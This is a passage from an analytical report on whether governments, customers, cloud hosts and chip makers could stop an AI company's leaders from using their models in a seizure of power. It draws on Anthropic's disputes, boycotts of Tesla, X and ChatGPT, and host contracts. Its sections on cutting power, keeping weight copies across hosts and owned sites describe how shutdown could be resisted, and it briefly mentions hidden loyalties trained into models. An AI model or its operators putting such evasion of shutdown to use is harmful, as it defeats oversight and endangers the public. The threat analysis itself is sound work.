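A government can make an AI company's other partners withdraw. Nvidia sells chips to both the military and Anthropic, and according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), Hegseth's announcement, taken literally, would have forced Nvidia to give up one customer or the other. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have faced the same choice, because they also sell cloud services to the military. Anthropic could easily have replaced $25 million a quarter in government sales, but not its chips and data centers.

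Hegseth had no authority to order this. Anthropic told customers that the formal designation applied only to their use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, and Lin later ruled that the wider order was illegal. In an overt seizure of power, the government would probably have much stronger legal grounds for such an order. An order would also give cautious hosts a reason to act together when each might otherwise wait for the others.

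These powers all depend on obedience. Anthropic complied with the export letter the same evening and took its complaints about the blacklist to court. Leaders who were already breaking the law might ignore such a letter, and officials would then have to go to the hosting companies or send the police to the data centers. Either step would work only if the government still functioned and people still followed its orders.

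The dispute also provides little evidence about whether officials would notice a secret plot, because Anthropic had stated its refusal openly. Hegseth nonetheless accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its two restrictions on use. If officials ever made a similar accusation that was true, the company's leaders could cite this case as a reason to doubt it.

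### When a government would hold back

A government that relies on a company's models may be slow to cut them off. Trump's ban on Anthropic took effect immediately for some agencies, but the Defense Department had six months to comply. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that time. In mid-June, three and a half months after the ban, the department still ran up to a third of its AI workflows on Claude.

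The government also came back to Anthropic for its new capabilities. Anthropic announced its Mythos model on April 7, while the D.C. Circuit case was under way. Within weeks, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. Officials who had called Anthropic a threat to national security still wanted its best model, even though they had other suppliers. If one company were far ahead of its rivals, a government that depended on it for cyber defense or intelligence would have even more reason to delay acting against it.

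In some cases, the government depends on an AI company less than it appears to. The military's copies of Claude do not change after installation and keep working without Anthropic's involvement. The government could therefore break with a company's leaders and keep using its existing copies, at least until they became outdated, but it would have to trust that nobody had trained a hidden loyalty into them.

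A government allied with the company's leaders would not try to stop them. The administration and Anthropic were already at odds over AI policy in 2026, so the speed of the ban shows how quickly a state can act against a company it dislikes. Officials might respond much more slowly to a friendly chief executive.

A head of state who wanted to seize power could also use these powers against companies that refused to help. Anthropic's two restrictions covered mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which a government could use to hold power by force. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting from the D.C. Circuit's ruling, warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

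## Boycotts over the political conduct of technology leaders

No AI company's leaders are known to have tried to seize power, so the closest evidence of how customers would react comes from boycotts over technology leaders' politics. Many Democrats stopped buying Teslas as Elon Musk moved to the right, advertisers left X after he bought it, and some ChatGPT users quit when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon. Musk's case is especially relevant because he also runs SpaceX, which now owns X and the AI developer xAI. Tesla and X lost much business over several years, but Musk kept control of both.

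### How many sales Tesla lost

*The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025), a study by four Yale economists, estimates how many US sales Tesla lost because of Musk's politics. It uses monthly county registrations of new electric and hybrid vehicles from March 2020 to April 2025, and divides the period at October 2022, when Musk completed his purchase of Twitter, now X. He then loosened the site's moderation of far-right posts, gave about $300 million to Republican candidates in the 2024 election and led DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office.

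Tesla's national sales figures cannot isolate the effect of politics, because the company also had few new models and faced more competitors. Gillingham and colleagues therefore compared counties with different shares of Democratic voters. If politics was driving buyers away, sales should have weakened most in Democratic counties, where Teslas had always sold best.

Democratic counties' lead over Republican counties in Tesla purchases grew each month before October 2022 and began to shrink afterward. Because the lead was already growing before then, the economists could not use the simplest comparison, which assumes that sales in the two groups of counties would have followed parallel trends without Musk's politics. They tried two other methods to measure the size of the reversal.

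One method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line. The table shows how fast the gap in monthly purchases per 10,000 registered vehicles was changing between two hypothetical counties, one all-Democratic and one all-Republican.

| Vehicles | Monthly change in the gap before October 2022 | Monthly change afterward | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla | +0.147 | −0.048 | −0.195 |
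| Other electric vehicles and hybrids | +0.171 | +0.361 | +0.191 |

The difference grows each month. In a county with 100,000 vehicles and 60% Democratic voters, the model implies that by April 2025, 30 months after the break, Tesla was selling about 35 fewer cars a month than it otherwise would have (0.195 × 30 × 0.6 × 10). Other makers gained almost exactly as many sales as Tesla lost, which suggests that people who rejected a Tesla bought another electric or hybrid car.

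The other method subtracts rivals' sales from Tesla's in each county and tracks how that difference changed in more and less Democratic places, without using the straight line. The difference was fairly steady before October 2022, which makes the comparison more believable. Each buyer who switches from Tesla to a rival changes the difference by two, because Tesla loses a sale and the rival gains one, so the economists halved the result.

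The straight-line method gives 1.02 million lost sales between October 2022 and April 2025, equal to 67% of the cars Tesla actually sold, and the other method gives 1.26 million, or 83%. The effect grew over time, and without it Tesla would have sold about 150% more cars in the first quarter of 2025.

### Doubts about the estimate

Industry analysts quoted in Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) were skeptical of such a large effect. It implies that Tesla would otherwise have sold between 1.0 and 1.1 million cars a year in the US, far above its peak of about 671,000 in 2023. Kenneth Gillingham replied that Tesla had planned for even higher sales and was still building factories and delivery centers when its growth stopped.

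Competition is a more serious problem for the study. Other carmakers were introducing more electric models during the same years. If those models appealed more to Democrats than to Republicans, both methods would count some of the sales Tesla lost to them as losses caused by Musk. The steady difference before October 2022 does not rule this out, because many of the new models came later.

The economists also had to assume that Musk's politics had no effect on Republican buyers. They tested this with a March 2025 YouGov poll and found that the assumption could make their estimate about 8% too low or 5% too high, a small error compared with the other uncertainties. The same poll is some of the best evidence that politics mattered. Among Democratic voters, 71% said Musk was at least part of the reason they did not have a Tesla or would not consider one. These respondents might never have bought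 a Tesla anyway, but it is hard to explain so many answers by competition alone.

Even a much smaller estimate would make this one of the most expensive political reactions to a chief executive on record. But for most of the period, Tesla's American sales leveled off instead of collapsing. Musk mainly lost sales growth, which is less likely to force a leader out than a sudden shortage of cash.

### What happened to Musk

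Early in 2025, Tesla investors asked Musk to spend less time on DOGE and more on the company (Fortune, 2025). In November, shareholders approved a pay package that could give him up to $1 trillion in stock over a decade if the company met a series of targets. The package received 75% of the vote (Michigan Public, 2025).

That figure overstates Musk's support among other shareholders because it includes his own shares, which did not count in earlier votes on his pay (Electrek, 2025). Many critics had probably sold their shares by then. Randall Peterson of London Business School said in *Musk Wins 1 Trillion Pay Package* (2025) that those who stayed had "drunk the Elon Kool-Aid". Shareholders who sell in protest give up their votes, so an investor boycott can leave a leader with more supportive shareholders.

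The most prominent opponent of Musk's pay award was Norway's sovereign wealth fund, Tesla's ninth-largest shareholder. It publicly objected to the size of the award, the dilution of other shareholders and Tesla's dependence on one person (Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s $1 Trillion Musk Award Opposed by Norway Wealth Fund* (2025)). It did not mention politics. A nonbinding proposal for Tesla to invest in Musk's AI company, xAI, had less shareholder support. It got 1.06 billion votes in favor and 916 million against, but failed because Tesla counts abstentions as votes against, and 473 million votes were abstentions (Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shareholders Didn’t Approve of Investment in Musk’s xAI* (2025)).

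Tesla's sales have since started to recover. It delivered 486,532 vehicles worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, about 30,000 more than analysts expected, and was on course to end two years of decline. Reuters' *Tesla quarterly deliveries beat as Europe demand recovers* (2026) reports that Tesla's registrations in the European Union rose by about two-thirds in the first eight months of the year, and that the Model Y became the best-selling car in France.

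This doesn't mean the boycotters forgave Musk. Rooprai and Sriram (2026), in *Tesla’s car business back on growth path*, attribute the European slump of 2025 partly to Musk's politics and partly to cheaper Chinese cars. They credit the rebound to government incentives, growing interest in electric cars and the comparison with a very weak year. In the United States, where Gillingham and colleagues measured the boycott, analysts expected third-quarter sales to fall after a $7,500 tax credit expired.

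Investors still valued Tesla at about $1.4 trillion in October 2026, mostly because of its plans for AI, robotaxis and humanoid robots. Car buyers have little influence over a valuation that depends so much on products they do not yet buy. Musk's other business interests were also expanding. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) said that SpaceX's stock market listing could make Musk the world's first trillionaire. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, disclosed that the company was evaluating a merger with Tesla.

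### The advertisers who left X

Advertisers could leave X much faster than drivers could replace their cars, and their departure cost X most of its advertising revenue. That revenue fell 66%, from $1.08 billion in the second quarter of 2022, the last before Musk took over, to $367 million in the same quarter of 2026 (Kirkland, 2026, *SpaceX Earnings Reveal X's Incredible Shrinking Ad Biz*).

X kept losing advertising revenue long after the first advertisers left. SpaceX's prospectus shows that this revenue fell by $595 million in 2024 alone, according to Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*. The marketing blog Digital Applied (2026) relays analyses of the same document that put the decline in 2025 at about $100 million, though revenue was already low by then.

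Some advertising business may be coming back. Advertising revenue rose from $343 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $367 million in the second. But SpaceX's finance chief attributed the increase to a rebuilt advertising system, and second-quarter revenue was still $83 million lower than a year earlier. If many advertisers have returned, they are spending much less than they used to.

Advertisers' motives were only partly political. They reportedly left X because it had become lax about hate speech, and a company can lose customers if its advertisement appears beside a racist post. Users had no such commercial reason to leave, and a network where everyone else still posts is hard to replace. *The "Non-Musk Effect" at Twitter* (2023) tracked the posts of self-described entrepreneurs in seven English-speaking countries over 71 weeks and found that fewer than 4% changed how often they posted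 in response to news of the takeover. Entrepreneurs may be unusually tolerant of Musk, and the study covers only the early period of his ownership.

In August 2024, X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several large companies, accusing them of conspiring to withhold "billions of dollars". It added more defendants in February 2025. The Next Web's *Judge throws out Musk’s advertising boycott lawsuit against X’s former sponsors* lists Mars, Unilever, Nestlé, Lego and Shell among the companies X sued. The complaint centered on the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, which the federation's members had founded in 2019 to set common standards for where their advertisements appeared.

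Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case in March 2026, ruling that X had not shown the kind of injury antitrust law covers, even if it had lost revenue or had to cut its prices (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026)). But the federation had announced the alliance's closure within days of the lawsuit, about 19 months before the ruling. X appealed, and the two sides settled in July. X dropped its claims, and the federation promised never to revive the alliance or start a similar one (Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026)).

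The lawsuit did not bring the money back, but it helped shut down the body through which advertisers could most easily have coordinated. An AI company's business customers would have reason to fear a similar lawsuit if they organized a boycott, at least while they still thought the dispute was an ordinary commercial one.

Musk could afford to lose X's advertisers. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that much of the growth came from renting out computing power. That revenue was more than ten times the $713 million a quarter in advertising that X had lost since 2022. A large share of the new money came from Anthropic, which needed the computing power regardless of what it thought of Musk's politics.

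### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, announced within hours of the government's ban on Anthropic in February 2026, set off the fastest of these reactions. The app-tracking firm Sensor Tower found that 295% more Americans deleted the ChatGPT app on February 28 than the day before. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) gives the typical daily change as 9%. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store grew by 775% the same day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

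ChatGPT's new downloads changed less. In the US, they rose 14% on the Friday, then fell 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, which left them about 6% below Thursday's level. Claude's rose 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, doubling in two days. The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows* cites another tracking firm, Appfigures, which found that Claude had overtaken ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time.

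These figures show how quickly people can change chatbots, but not how much money OpenAI lost. Deleting an app does not cancel a subscription, and many of those who deleted it may have been using the free version. A percentage increase in deletions is also hard to interpret without the number of people who normally delete the app.

The organizers of the QuitGPT campaign claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. This total included people who had only shared boycott messages (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*). Even if all 1.5 million had canceled a $20 monthly plan, OpenAI would have lost $360 million a year, or 1.4% of its annualized revenue of about $25 billion at the time.

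OpenAI's revenue still grew by more than half between February and August, and Sam Altman remained chief executive. Revenue might have grown faster without the boycott, and sales to businesses could have offset the loss of some subscribers, but no lasting damage is visible in total revenue.

### Speed and substitutes

| Company | Best measure of the loss | How fast it happened | Later course | What buyers used instead |
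| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla | 1.0 to 1.26 million US sales (estimate) | Grew over two and a half years | Global sales recovering in 2026 | Other electric cars and hybrids |
| X | 66% of quarterly advertising revenue | Over four years | Little recovery by mid-2026 | Other places to advertise |
| ChatGPT | Deletions up 295% in one day | Within days | Revenue up by more than half in six months | Claude and other chatbots |

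Much of the difference in speed comes from how often people buy. Tesla owners have already paid for their cars and may not need another for years. Most of an AI company's customers pay every month or for each use, so a boycott could hurt the company far sooner than the one against Tesla did. The ChatGPT campaign is a better guide to how quickly customers might leave, though it also shows how soon such a reaction can fade.

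The customers who left had good alternatives. Gillingham and colleagues found that buyers who avoided Tesla switched nearly one-for-one to other electric and hybrid cars, and ChatGPT's critics could install Claude in a minute. X's users had no equally good substitute, and most stayed. Customers of an AI company far ahead of its rivals might stay for the same reason.

Lost sales did not give the boycotters power to remove a leader. Tesla's customers could not vote on whether Musk kept his job, and the shareholders who could were still hoping for gains from robots and AI. Musk owned enough of his companies that a boycott could cost billions without threatening his control.

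### Would a seizure of power provoke more?

These leaders did nothing comparable to a coup. Supporting a candidate and selling software to the military are legal, and many Americans approve of both. An overt seizure of power would threaten customers' own rights and property, including those of customers who had admired the leader, so the reaction would probably be much larger.

The Tesla study offers some support for this. The estimated losses seem to have accelerated in late 2024, when Musk became closely associated with Trump's campaign, which suggests that buyers reacted more strongly as his conduct became more partisan. Musk's admirers did little to replace the buyers Tesla lost. In NBC polls, the share of Republicans with a positive view of Musk rose from 30% in August 2021 to 75% in March 2025. But in the YouGov poll, only 3% of Republican voters called Musk a reason to have or consider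 a Tesla, and 7% called him a reason not to. People seem more willing to reject a product because of a leader they dislike than to buy one because of a leader they like.

The polls also give a reason to expect less from boycotts. While Republicans warmed to Musk, the share of Democrats with a negative view of him rose from 28% to 92%. Tesla suffered so badly because Democrats had been its best customers, and a company whose customers mostly shared its leader's politics would have lost much less. The ChatGPT campaign was also partly partisan. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), users who quit cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group that supports Trump.

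A leader who seized power would probably claim to be protecting the country from the other side, and some customers would believe it. Foreign governments might react differently from the leader's own. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) reports that SpaceX warned investors that a quarrel with the Trump administration could lose it government contracts, which supply about a fifth of its revenue, and that appearing close to Washington could put off foreign governments and commercial customers.

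A seizure of power would very likely drive away more customers than leaders' partisanship has, but perhaps not close to all of them. If half the public opposed the leader and Anthropic lost half its metered revenue as a result, its reserves could still cover the loss for many months.

Even that comparison holds only if businesses, which supply most of Anthropic's revenue, would behave like angry consumers. The businesses that left X were protecting brands the public could see on the site. A bank that uses Claude to review documents is much less exposed, because few of its customers know which model it uses. Campaigners would have to find out which companies were still buying Claude and persuade the public to punish them.

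## Companies that host the computing

Cloud hosts can stop an AI company's models by switching off the machines they run on, which physically takes minutes. A host's contract may allow a shutdown immediately or only after months of notice. A company that uses several hosts can keep working if one cuts it off.

### What a host controls

A data center built for AI can hold hundreds of thousands of chips. Colossus 1, a SpaceX site in Memphis that Anthropic began renting in May 2026, has over 220,000 chips and more than 300 megawatts of capacity, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

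Electricity reaches the chips through transformers, backup batteries and circuit breakers. Technicians can stop the chips immediately by opening the breakers and keeping the batteries from taking over. If the chips are training a model, this erases only the work done since the last checkpoint, a copy of the model that the training software saves at regular intervals.

Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which pumps carry away in water or another coolant. If the pumps stop, the chips slow down and then switch themselves off, usually within minutes. A host would rarely shut chips down this way, because overheating can damage its own equipment.

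The host also runs two kinds of network. Links inside the building let thousands of chips work on one model, and fiber lines to the outside carry customers' requests and engineers' commands. Unplugging the outside lines would cut off every customer, but a job already running inside could continue. To stop an AI system that was working by itself, the host would have to cut the internal links or the power as well.

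The host can also disable one tenant's account without affecting others in the same building. In an ordinary cloud, the tenant's engineers start machines and open files through the host's software, using credentials that the host can cancel. A company whose AI was very good at hacking might interfere with this software, but it would have more trouble interfering with a circuit breaker that someone has to open by hand.

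If the host's staff control the building's guards and door badges, the tenant's engineers cannot walk in and turn the machines back on after the host shuts them off.

Billing works more slowly. An unpaid invoice stops nothing by itself, but it can give the host a contractual reason to suspend service.

### Rented clouds, leased chips and owned sites

Anthropic rents most of its compute from cloud companies. Kahn notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google own both the data centers and the chips that Claude runs on. These hosts control everything from the circuit breakers to Anthropic's cloud accounts. Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX at the Colossus 1 data center is similar, but Anthropic rents the whole building, so SpaceX could cut the power without disturbing other tenants.

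Anthropic is also building up a different arrangement, which it calls Anthropic Direct. According to Cape Fear Advisors, citing the prospectus, Anthropic leases chips and puts them in dedicated facilities. It secures the data center space early and commits to chips later, when its needs are clearer. The landlord of such a building typically runs the power and cooling, while the tenant runs its own software and accounts. The owner of the leased chips may have no staff on site.

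An AI company can also own the building and the chips, as Google, Meta and SpaceX do at many of their sites, so that no landlord could intervene. The power utility could disconnect the site, but backup generators can often power a data center for a day or more, and some sites generate their own electricity. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers.

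| Arrangement | Who runs power and cooling | Who controls the accounts | Outsider best placed to stop the machines | Time needed after deciding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rented cloud | Cloud host | Cloud host | Cloud host | Minutes |
| Leased chips in a dedicated building | Usually the landlord | AI company | Landlord | Minutes to hours |
| Owned site | AI company | AI company | Power utility or police | Hours to days |

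The times are rough estimates of the physical work alone, assuming that on-site staff cooperate and nobody stops them by force.

Anthropic intends to replace expensive short-term compute with Anthropic Direct as the new facilities open. Cloud hosts would then control a smaller share of its machines. Landlords would still control the electricity, but they couldn't disable an account as a cloud company can, and they may know less about what their tenant does.

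### Amazon's removal of Parler

A host that can stop the machines in minutes may have agreed by contract not to. It can still suspend a customer who breaks its rules, or end service after giving the notice the contract requires. It can also break the contract and risk paying damages.

Amazon suspended Parler, a social network popular with conservatives, from its cloud in January 2021. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) describes the events. Amazon said it had repeatedly complained to Parler in the preceding weeks about posts that encouraged violence. On January 6, supporters of President Trump stormed the Capitol. On January 9, Amazon emailed Parler that it would suspend all services at 11:59 p.m. the next day, which gave Parler between 24 and 48 hours to prepare. Parler went offline on the night of January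 10.

Parler sued the following morning, arguing that its agreement gave it 30 days to fix a breach before Amazon could end the contract. Judge Barbara Rothstein found that the next clause let Amazon terminate "immediately upon notice" whenever it had the right to suspend, and that Amazon could suspend any customer it determined to be in breach. Parler did not deny that posts on its site had broken Amazon's rules. On January 21, Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore service while the lawsuit continued.

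Parler told the court that the suspension threatened it with "extinction". Rothstein accepted that its injuries might be irreparable, but Parler weakened its case by admitting that money could compensate for much of the harm. Courts are generally reluctant to force a company to resume a service when damages would be enough compensation. This favors a host that suspends service first, because even a customer that eventually wins in court may spend months without computing.

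The case also shows how hard it can be to find a replacement. Rosenblatt (2021), in *Parler loses early legal battle*, reported on the day of the ruling that Parler had only a bare-bones web presence that relied on a Russian-owned service. Parler, a website with about 15 million accounts, needed ordinary servers, which are much easier to find than hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

Amazon's rules prohibited activities that were illegal or might harm others, so an overt seizure of power would almost certainly have breached them. But Parler was easier to remove than a frontier AI company would be. The offending posts were public, and Amazon acted three days after a widely watched riot. Amazon also had far less money at stake with Parler than it has with Anthropic.

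### How much of this applies to Anthropic

Parler signed its agreement with Amazon in 2018. A customer that spends billions of dollars can negotiate its own terms, and has good reason to ask for protection against sudden suspension. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists a chip lease and several financing agreements with suppliers among the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's October prospectus, but no contract for cloud hosting. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Amazon, Google or Microsoft could suspend Anthropic as quickly as Amazon suspended Parler.

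Anthropic has disclosed more about its own right to leave. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic can end its agreements with those three hosts only if the host seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach. Anthropic must also spend a minimum amount with each host, whether or not it uses the capacity. These terms protect the hosts' income, but they do not show what protection Anthropic has if a host wants to stop serving it.

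| Way out for a host | What the host needs | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspension, on Parler's terms | A finding by Amazon that the customer broke the agreement | None required beyond the notice itself |
| Termination for a breach the customer could fix, on Parler's terms | A serious breach that remains unfixed | 30 days |
| Cancellation, on SpaceX's terms with Anthropic | No reason, but only after an initial period | 90 days |
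| Breaking the contract | Willingness to face a lawsuit | None |

A host that broke its contract would normally owe the tenant the extra cost of renting similar machines elsewhere, and perhaps some lost profit, unless the contract capped the amount. During an overt seizure of power, the host would have little reason to fear damages, because few judges would punish it for refusing to serve people who were overthrowing the government. It would worry more about damages in the preceding weeks, when it had suspicions but the tenant could still present itself as a law-abiding customer.

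### $895 billion of commitments

Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in total commitments, mostly for compute, in its amended filing of November 2. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)). About half, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030.

About $213.8 billion (24%) of the $895.4 billion is conditional or terminable. The filing, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, says these arrangements have "exercisable termination rights" or conditions that must be met before they start. A supplier may still need to raise money, find a building or get a permit. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility.

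Most of this $213.8 billion pays for capacity that Anthropic does not have yet. Of the $69.8 billion due in the year from October 2026, only $4.3 billion was conditional or terminable. If partners backed out of the rest of the $213.8 billion, they would reduce what Anthropic could run in 2028 or 2030, but a leader planning to seize power within months would lose very little.

The total also measures what Anthropic has promised to pay, not what its hosts have promised to keep supplying. A host with a right to suspend service could shut off machines that the filing lists as a firm ten-year commitment.

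### The SpaceX agreements

SpaceX's terms with Anthropic are the best documented, because both companies have described them to investors. They have changed quickly. Anthropic first rented only Colossus 1. On May 20, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) valued an expanded deal at nearly $45 billion over three years. Either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to a passage from SpaceX's prospectus reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. By June, SpaceX had specified that neither party could give notice during the first three months.

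The deal has since grown again. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. It expects the bill to reach about $3.1 billion a month, two and a half times the earlier contract rate, once SpaceX delivers all the capacity in December 2026. There are now two main agreements, whose initial periods end in January and March 2027. After that, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

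Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, calculate that the earliest either party could leave by giving notice is early April 2027 for one agreement and the end of May for the other. If SpaceX decided in early December 2026 to leave this way, Anthropic would therefore keep some of the machines for about 17 weeks and the rest for about 25. Under the June terms, SpaceX could have left by early November. As the deal grew, the two companies lengthened the time needed to withdraw, at least until the initial periods end.

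Breaking the agreements would be faster than ending them lawfully, but it could be expensive. Suppose SpaceX switched off all the compute it supplies to Anthropic in early December, and Anthropic could find equivalent compute at a price 50% higher, a figure chosen only for illustration. Anthropic would pay an extra $1.55 billion a month until the date SpaceX could lawfully have left, for a total of $6 billion to $9 billion, depending on how the capacity is divided between the two agreements. Anthropic might also be unable to find that much compute at any price.

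After early 2027, SpaceX could leave without giving a reason. On June 1, its lawyers explained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, why SpaceX had not published the contracts. They said either party could use the 90-day right "without adverse contractual consequences", and argued that the chips "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier compute was so scarce.

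### Musk's right to "reclaim the compute"

Musk has also claimed a right that would matter more in a seizure of power. On May 7, the day after Anthropic announced the deal, he wrote on X that SpaceX would rent compute to AI companies that were taking the right steps to make their AI good for humanity. According to the newsletter Sensemaker, which reproduced the post, he added that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" from a customer whose AI took part in "actions that harm humanity".

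The only known source for this right is Musk's post. Fortune (2026) found that it was missing from the formal press release. SpaceX's prospectus and Anthropic's October account of the agreements include only the 90-day right to terminate. The contracts are not public, and they may contain such a clause or a general rule against illegal use that would have much the same effect.

If the contract contained Musk's exact words, they would still leave room for argument. They cover actions by Anthropic's AI, and an executive who used Claude to take power could insist that the AI was protecting humanity from something worse. The wording doesn't name anyone to settle that disagreement or include a notice period.

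Musk also has commercial reasons to take the chips back. SpaceX develops Grok, a rival to Claude. In late May, Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease and said SpaceX "might need it back at some point" if compute became very scarce, though he promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" (The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*). If he accused Anthropic of harming humanity and took the chips back, other hosts might suspect that he was trying to weaken a competitor, and they might wait for better evidence before acting themselves.

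Musk's post may still deter a leader who planned to use compute at SpaceX's sites. SpaceX runs the buildings, and Musk has publicly claimed a right to take the compute back. Musk could cut off access within minutes, before any dispute over the contract was resolved.

### How several hosts weaken each one

The larger a host's share of Anthropic's compute, the more it could take away from the company. The table shows Anthropic's largest disclosed cloud commitments, with the three long ones spread evenly over their terms from October 2026.

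| Host | Commitment | Runs until | Average per month | How Anthropic can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | $3.1 billion at full delivery | 90 days' notice after the initial periods |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | About $1.4 billion | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | About $1.0 billion | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
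| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | About $0.6 billion | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft, except for capacity never delivered |

On these averages, SpaceX would receive about half of the $6.1 billion a month. The averages are crude, because the other three figures are minimums and Anthropic may spend less at first and more later. But Anthropic's recent spending suggests a similar share. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its total compute bill. SpaceX received almost exactly that amount from its largest customer, reportedly Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors point out the match but do not conclude that the two sums are the same money.

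SpaceX's share of Anthropic's computing power is probably smaller than its share of Anthropic's compute spending. Anthropic told investors that short-term compute costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. If short-term compute costs 50% more, spending half the budget on it buys about 40% of the total compute.

Losing 40% of its compute would badly hurt the company's business, but its leaders could limit the effect on their own projects by cutting off customers. Suppose the company has 100 units of compute and uses 25 to serve customers, in line with Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026. If SpaceX withdrew 40 units and the leaders cut off every customer, they would have 60 units for their own projects, a fifth less than the 75 they had before.

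A plan that needed half of the company's original compute could therefore survive the loss of SpaceX, but it would probably fail if Google or Amazon also left in the same week. If the company had only one host, that host could stop the plan by withdrawing.

### Moving the work elsewhere

A company that loses a host can try to move the work to another. The model itself is easy to move. Its weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, might fill two terabytes, which a fast commercial link of 100 gigabits per second would carry in under three minutes. Ten petabytes of training data would take more than nine days on the same link. A company that already uses several hosts can keep copies of the model at each, so it would still have the model if one host locked its storage.

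Adapting the software can take longer. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and a program tuned for Nvidia's chips will not run well on them without substantial changes. Engineers also have to test the model on the new machines before they send requests to it. Anthropic has already done much of this work because it uses both Nvidia's chips and Google's.

An AI company can move the work of answering requests to another host more easily than it can move training. Each copy of a model needs only a small group of chips, so the company can run extra copies on whatever chips its other hosts have free. A large training run needs many thousands of chips with very fast links between them, usually at one site, so spare chips spread across several hosts are a poor substitute.

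The hardest part of replacing a host is finding the chips. The analyst Harrison Rolfes told Morningstar that capacity under contract is different from capacity with power and permits. Anthropic (2026) expected the chips from its April agreement with Google and Broadcom to start coming online in 2027, about nine months later at the earliest. Getting chips at Colossus 1 took only about a month, because SpaceX had already built the site and moved its own training to a newer one, Colossus 2. A company that lost a host during an overt seizure would need a similar deal, with an owner who had working chips to spare and would rent them to the people behind the coup.

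## Chip makers and the hardware already installed

New chips take months to make and install, so a company that had just lost a host could not quickly buy replacements. The same delay limits what chip makers can do to an AI company. If they refused to supply it, the company would stop growing, but its installed chips would keep running.

### From design to delivery

Nvidia and AMD design AI chips and sell them to cloud hosts and AI companies. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, with Broadcom. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips for all four companies, printing the circuits onto silicon wafers. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that sits beside each processor. Other firms build the finished chips into servers and racks and ship them to data centers.

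| Stage | Main companies | When an AI company would notice a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML, Tokyo Electron | After a year or more |
| Manufacture | TSMC | After several months |
| Memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | After weeks or months, once stocks ran out |
| Design and sale | Nvidia, AMD, Google with Broadcom | At the next shipment |

These times are rough estimates. They are longest at the start of the supply chain because chips already in production would still reach customers. If TSMC stopped making Nvidia's chips today, Nvidia could still sell chips for months from wafers in progress and finished stock.

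TSMC would also struggle to cut off just one AI company. It sells to chip designers, which sell many of their chips to cloud hosts, which rent them to AI companies. Even Nvidia has this problem. Anthropic rents the Nvidia chips in Colossus 1 from SpaceX, so to keep new chips away from Anthropic, Nvidia would have to refuse to supply SpaceX or make SpaceX promise not to rent them to Anthropic.

The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) estimates that chips Broadcom helps design will make up over 70% of Anthropic's compute by the end of the decade, while Nvidia's share will peak in 2027. The three memory makers all bought shares in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May (Smalera, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1*), so they have a financial reason to keep supplying it.

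### If deliveries stopped for a year

AI companies plan to grow so fast that losing access to new chips would badly disrupt their plans. 22V Research expects Anthropic to go from 2 gigawatts of compute at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade, roughly doubling every year. In a fast year, a company might plan to triple its compute.

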